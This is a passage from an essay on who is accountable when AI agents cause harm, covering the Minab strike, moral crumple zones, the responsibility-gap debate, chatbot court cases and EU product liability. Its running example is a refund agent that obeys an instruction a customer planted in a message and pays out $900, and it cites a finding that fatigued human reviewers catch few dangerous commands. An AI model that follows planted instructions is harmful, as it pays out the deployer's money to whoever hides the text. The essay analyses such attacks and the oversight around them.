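An extra hour with the same record might therefore have changed nothing. It would have helped if a reviewer had used it to compare old and new satellite images, which showed added walls and a separate entrance. Semafor could not establish whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

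The companies involved have said little to establish what part their software played in the Minab strike. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir saw no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site.

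As of 26 November, the US government had published no findings from its investigation of the Iran school strike. Investigators submitted theirs to the military's Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, but an official said the command needed to examine the matter further. By July, members of Congress were demanding their release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Press accounts of the unpublished report, such as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), mention outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system.

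If Amodei and Petraeus are right, a person approved the strike, but their approval has not produced an account of it. Congress has the power to ask questions, but nine months later it had no public answer. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the results afterwards, not in whether a person or a machine decides.

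Semafor's sources blame humans for the strike, but that could mean the officer who gave the final approval or the officials who failed over several years to update the record and connect the systems. The official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers. Punishing only the last person to approve the target would not hold most of those layers accountable.

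### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this danger a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They made serious mistakes and received much of the blame. But automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them just when the instruments had become confusing.

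The nearest human can still be at fault under Elish's idea. The pilots did make mistakes, and a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds knows that they have not read the files. But the idea is a reason to ask how much control the person had and who limited it.

### A clerk with 400 refunds a day

Suppose the retailer responds to the $900 loss by sending every refund to one clerk, who approves 400 in an eight-hour day. Without breaks, that leaves 72 seconds for each. The clerk's screen shows the order number, the amount, the fraud score and the agent's reason, but the clerk has to click to see the customer's message. The manager expects the queue to be empty by five o'clock.

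At three in the afternoon, another customer plants an instruction in a message. The agent recommends a $900 refund under the goodwill policy, and the clerk approves it. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already seen 50 requests caught about one dangerous command in 20. This clerk has seen about 300 requests. Reviewing refunds differs from checking commands, so the clerk's catch rate may be different, but there is little reason to expect the clerk to do well.

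The audit log now looks better than it did after the first refund because it has an approval entry with a real person's name, from a system the agent cannot write to. An auditor who checks the $200 rule will find that the retailer complied. The board can see who approved the payment and may be tempted not to investigate further.

The clerk could have opened the message, and the board can fairly ask why the clerk didn't. But if reading each message and deciding took two minutes, 400 refunds would take more than 13 hours. The clerk could have checked this case only by neglecting others, and couldn't have known beforehand which one mattered. If the board dismisses the clerk and keeps the target of 400, it has used the clerk as a moral crumple zone. The person who set the target knew, or could easily have worked out, how little time it left for each refund.

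Now suppose the clerk handles only refunds above $200, which come to 40 a day and allow 12 minutes for each. The message appears on the screen before the agent's recommendation, the clerk has been trained to spot planted instructions, and nobody counts refusals against them. A clerk who approves the $900 refund without reading the message in these conditions has failed at a job they could have done, and can fairly be held accountable. If the clerk read the message carefully but the trick was too well hidden to notice, the board should review the training and the payment limit.

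Most real jobs fall somewhere between these two. A clerk with 150 refunds a day might keep up on a quiet day and fall behind in the week after Christmas. The clerk should then tell the manager that proper review has become impossible, and the manager is responsible for what happens next. Day complained at Cigna, and her supervisor told her that he had heard her concerns "loud and clear" but her productivity had to rise.

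The retailer can test which kind of job it has created by adding fake refund requests to the queue, half with planted instructions and half that look odd but are valid, and counting how many of each the clerk refuses. If the clerk refuses only 14 of 100 requests with planted instructions, the approvals offer little protection, and a manager who has seen that result cannot later tell the board that a person was checking every refund.

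## Whether machine decisions leave nobody responsible

When a manager sets a clerk an impossible target, the board can at least question the manager. According to premise 5 of the argument about agents, a growing share of decisions will have no such person behind them. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether there are responsibility gaps, meaning harms for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. Courts have to decide who bears the loss before that debate is settled.

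### Matthias's argument

The debate goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), whose argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The people who make and use learning machines cannot predict or control some of what those machines do.
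3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of what these machines do.

Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who has control of an ordinary product. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that.

A machine that learns upsets this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses what it has learned to steer. The rover falls into a hole, but the operator on Earth never told it to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound, the code was correct, and the rover relied on what it had learned on Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half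 an hour. The lift's maker has to allow some errors because the lift learns by trial and error.

The refund agent differs slightly because its language model normally stays the same while it works. It is hard to predict because customers can write anything and the model chooses its actions partly at random. The difference probably doesn't matter much to the argument. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that complicated systems can produce responsibility gaps even if they do not learn.

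### Does blame require foresight?

People are often blamed for harms they did not foresee. A driver who never has the brakes checked may not know they are about to fail, but is still at fault when they do. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, gives the example of an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify the risks. She cannot control it or predict what it will do, and it injures bystanders. She is to blame anyway, because she did not take reasonable care. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only where nobody was careless or meant any harm.

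This is a strong objection to step 1, at least if "control" means control at the moment of the accident. Matthias partly concedes it in a footnote, saying that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calling this "a different point". It would be the main point for the retailer's board, which wants to know who launched an agent with an unlimited payment tool. That person had control over the launch.

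Step 2 depends on how much a person has to foresee. Matthias rejects the reply that engineers can predict a learning machine statistically, for instance that 97% of lifts will run close to their best performance, because a statistic does not guarantee that a particular lift will work. But a person can be responsible for a risk without having such a guarantee. A company that knows one in a thousand of its ladders will snap is not excused by not knowing which one. Similarly, the retailer could have known that customers try to trick agents, even though it could not have predicted a $900 payment at 14:02. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road while knowing that nobody could adequately predict its behaviour.

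Königs then asks defenders of the gap to describe conduct that would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine caused the harm but blameless if an autonomous one did. The best candidate is a careful company that has bad luck. Suppose the retailer had tested its agent on thousands of planted instructions, capped its payments at $200 and had staff check a sample, and a new trick still cost it $180. If ordinary software had made the same payment, a programmer would have made a mistake in the code. With the agent, there may be no such mistake. Yet we do not blame careful programmers for every bug they write, so the difference is smaller than it first appears.

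Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, accept this result and deny that there are any responsibility gaps. In their view, either nobody is to blame for a harm, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think we should ask instead whether the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable.

The difficulty then is deciding what counts as "acceptable". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a similar position held by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is culpable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes the very point in dispute, that people can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges. They also worry about leaving the standard to engineers, who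 may honestly believe they did everything anyone could expect. For much the same reason, courts hearing medical negligence cases have become less willing to rely only on doctors' opinions.

Each side is right about some tasks. A payment tool with no spending limit falls below any sensible standard, whatever the experts think. It is much harder to say how often an agent may give a wrong answer about nut allergies before its maker counts as careless.

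### Could the machine be responsible?

Matthias assumes step 3 without arguing for it, because the paper is about the responsibility of people. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process. If that process can extend to new kinds of things, perhaps people can direct some of their ordinary responses to wrongdoing at the machine. They can already correct it, restrict it or take it out of service.

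These responses are useful, but an agent with nothing to lose cannot compensate anyone or be deterred by a penalty. Some lawyers and legislators have suggested making AI systems legal persons, which could then hold funds or insurance. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that this could divert attention from the people who ought to prevent the harm. A company could also limit its losses by giving the agent very little money. Step 3 therefore holds as a claim about blame, even if machines could be responsible in other senses.

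### Would a gap matter?

Königs argues that even if a few real responsibility gaps remain, they do not free people to be careless, because carelessness makes people blameworthy and so closes the gap. A retailer that stops testing its agent, for example, becomes blameworthy again. Königs is answering the usual fear that people who cannot be blamed will stop taking care.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This objection is mostly about the word "gap". Königs defines a gap as a case in which nobody is responsible because the system acted autonomously, whether or not anyone wants someone to blame. If "gap" has to imply a problem, Königs can call these cases something else.

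A better reply to Königs is that fear of blame encourages care only if investigators can tell who was careless. Königs considers a machine that one person designed, built and operated, and deliberately leaves aside cases with many contributors, but at least three companies contributed to the refund agent.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has gone wrong by treating responsibility as a single thing. They divide the gap into four:

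| Kind of gap | What is missing | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A new trick gets past an agent that everyone had tested and limited with care |
| Moral accountability | The ability of people to explain their actions to each other | A support manager cannot tell a customer why the agent refused her refund |
| Public accountability | An explanation that officials owe to a public forum | A tax office uses a similar agent, and its supplier will not say how it works |
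| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing the harm is their job and are able and willing to do it | Nobody at the retailer or the software company thinks that capping the payment tool is up to them |

The philosophers' argument is mostly about the first row, but the $900 refund belongs mainly in the last. One person who knew that limiting payments was their job could have prevented it, without any theory of learning machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a similar condition for meaningful human control: for each relevant action of a system, it should be possible to identify at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what the system can and cannot do, and who knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for that action.

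A company can apply that test before launch by asking for the person's name. It should also check that the person has power over the agent, since an "AI owner" without that power would fail the test.

### Nobody responsible, or nobody found

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. She described four barriers to accountability, none of which depends on machine learning. One was the problem of many hands, an older term for the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people have contributed to an outcome. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without accepting liability for it.

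When many people are involved, two different situations can look alike from outside. In one, somebody is responsible but investigators cannot find out who. Suppose the payment tool came with a $200 cap and somebody switched it off in March. Employees of the retailer and the software company shared one administrator's account, so the log records the change but not who made it. Separate accounts would have let investigators identify that person.

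Now suppose the records are perfect. They show that the software company sold the tool without a cap because its manual told customers to set one. The retailer's buyer had read only the brochure, which said the agent "follows your refund policy". An engineer at the retailer copied the limit into the prompt, following an example in the manual. The model's developer had published a warning against relying on prompts for security, but the retailer never saw it. Each party has a partial excuse, and a better log would not change that. A forum would have to judge how much each of them should have known.

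An inquiry would probably find several people slightly at fault rather than nobody responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that tracing a computer-related accident usually leads in many directions, because a single error is seldom the cause. But people can easily shift the blame for small faults to each other, and a board that wants one culprit may pick the engineer.

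*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective, and proposes replacing it with "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments". A similar distinction would help companies too, because better records can fix a shortage of evidence, but if the people who understand the risk have no power to reduce it, the company has to reorganise.

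### The airline and its chatbot

A court can often avoid deciding which employee was at fault, or whether any of them deserves blame, by treating the company as a single party. Königs notes that even in morality, a duty to compensate someone is distinct from blameworthiness, and it may sometimes be fair to make a blameless person pay.

The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused his request.

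Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal read this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He received about C$812, including interest and fees.

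Moffatt won the case against Air Canada with a screenshot of the chatbot's wrong answer. Nobody had to explain why the chatbot gave that answer, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system it was. The case shows that a customer may need very little traceability to win compensation. It is a weak precedent, however, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and because the case concerned a statement rather than an action such as a payment.

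### Rulings since then

Later cases have involved the companies that build the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs sued Workday, which supplied the screening software, instead of the employers. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, meaning someone who carries out a task for them. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

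Also in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son. The parties agreed to settle the following January, so no court will decide in that case whether the chatbot's design was at fault. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI not to repeat a false statement that its chatbot Grok had made about a campaign group, treating the statement as the company's own.

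A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is closer to the refund agent because it concerns what an agent did. Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon for a user who has logged in. In March 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary order against Perplexity, finding it likely that the agent had the users' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. No court in any of these cases accepted that the software, rather than a company, had to answer for the act.

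### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has rewritten its 1985 law on defective products. The revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product, whether or not it was careless, and expressly counts software as a product.

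The directive conflicts with much of Matthias's argument about the lift. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning, and according to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. A manufacturer can avoid liability if the defect was impossible to discover given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although countries may restrict this defence. Where the defence succeeds, the injured person bears the loss, which leaves a gap much like the one Matthias described.

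The rules on evidence make poor records expensive. Suppose the retailer's agent tells a parent that a cake is safe for a child with a nut allergy, and the child ends up in hospital. The parent sues the software company that made the agent. The claim could proceed like this:

1. The parent presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the conversation and the hospital's report.
2. The court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has, such as the log, the agent's instructions and the results of safety tests. The court has to keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.
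3. If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. The company can try to rebut the presumption, for which it will need records.

A company takes a risk if it keeps no log, even though it has to disclose only evidence at its disposal. If the technical complexity of the case makes it excessively difficult for the parent to prove a defect, and a defect is likely, the court must presume one, and the company would have no log to use in its defence. Injured people generally have three years to sue after they learn of the harm, its cause and the company responsible, up to ten years after the product went on sale. A company that deletes its logs after the AI Act's minimum of six months could be without evidence for most of that time.

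The directive has limits that matter a great deal for agents. It compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. The software company might also argue that bad advice is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument about a newspaper that printed harmful health advice. A court could distinguish an agent that produces the advice from a newspaper that prints it, but it might not.

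The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people sue over a company's fault, including in discrimination cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Those claims still depend on each country's law.

### Who would pay in the refund case?

The same agent can leave different companies with the bill, depending on the harm:

| Party | The $900 refund | The wrong allergy advice |
|---|---|---|
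| Retailer | Bears the loss unless it can recover the money | Could owe damages for careless advice, as Air Canada did |
| Software company | Owes the retailer whatever their contract provides | Liable as the manufacturer if the agent was defective |
| Model developer | Probably owes the retailer nothing, because they have no contract | Also liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective |
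| Fraud-score company | Owes nothing if the score was accurate | Not involved |
| Author of the planted text | Has to return the money, if anyone can find them | Not involved |

The new directive does not help the retailer in the first case, because the retailer is a company and has lost only money. *Moffatt* does not help the customer keep the refund either. Moffatt reasonably believed what the chatbot told him, whereas a customer who plants an instruction knows that the retailer has not agreed to pay. If the agent had promised $900 to an honest customer, that customer would be in a much better position.

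If a stranger's planted text had caused the allergy advice, the software company could not reduce what it owed the child by blaming the stranger. Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective product stays fully liable even if someone else's act contributed to the harm. This is sensible, because the stranger may be impossible to trace and the company could have defended the agent against such tricks.

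In disputes between companies, the contract matters most, and large suppliers usually write it. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and worse placed to spot the risks. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent harm to be responsible for preventing it. In the refund case, that could be either company, since each could have capped the payment tool. For a hidden weakness in the language model, it would almost certainly be the developer.

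### What a payment leaves undone

Premise 5 is wrong if it means that machine decisions commonly leave nobody to hold to account. Some person or company chose to use the agent, and a forum can question that choice even if nobody could have predicted the particular decision. Cases in which everyone took proper care do occur, but they are probably uncommon, and they occur with bridges and medicines too. There is no good evidence that they are a growing share of decisions. Agents are spreading, but so far many of their failures involve familiar mistakes such as missing limits and unread warnings.

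A weaker version of the claim that machine decisions leave nobody responsible is right. A company can pay for a harm without providing most of what people want from accountability.

Compensation can come without an explanation, as Air Canada's payment to Moffatt did. This may not trouble someone who is owed a small refund. But if an agent refuses someone credit, she may care more about getting an explanation than about compensation, and product liability law will not get her one.

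Deterrence can fail as well. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 10,000 refunds of $50 each, and one customer in a hundred pursues a claim. If each claim costs the retailer $150, including the refund, it pays out $15,000 and keeps $495,000 that belongs to the other customers. The retailer is liable in every case but still profits greatly from the fault. Group lawsuits and regulators can change this calculation, but only if someone notices the pattern. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that liability is a weak incentive for companies that can easily afford to pay, and that it usually does not apply to risky conduct until somebody can prove harm.

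Finally, an order to pay damages does not oblige the retailer to correct its agent, though an injunction like the one in Hamburg can at least forbid a company to repeat a particular falsehood. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists gaps in regulation that include mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop dangerous AI, liability and redress. In Australia, a joint parliamentary committee has made more than 40 recommendations in its final report on AI, including a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* (2026).

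Reporting would matter even for something as small as the refund. If the software company quietly credits the retailer $900, every other shop that bought the same agent still has a payment tool with no limit.
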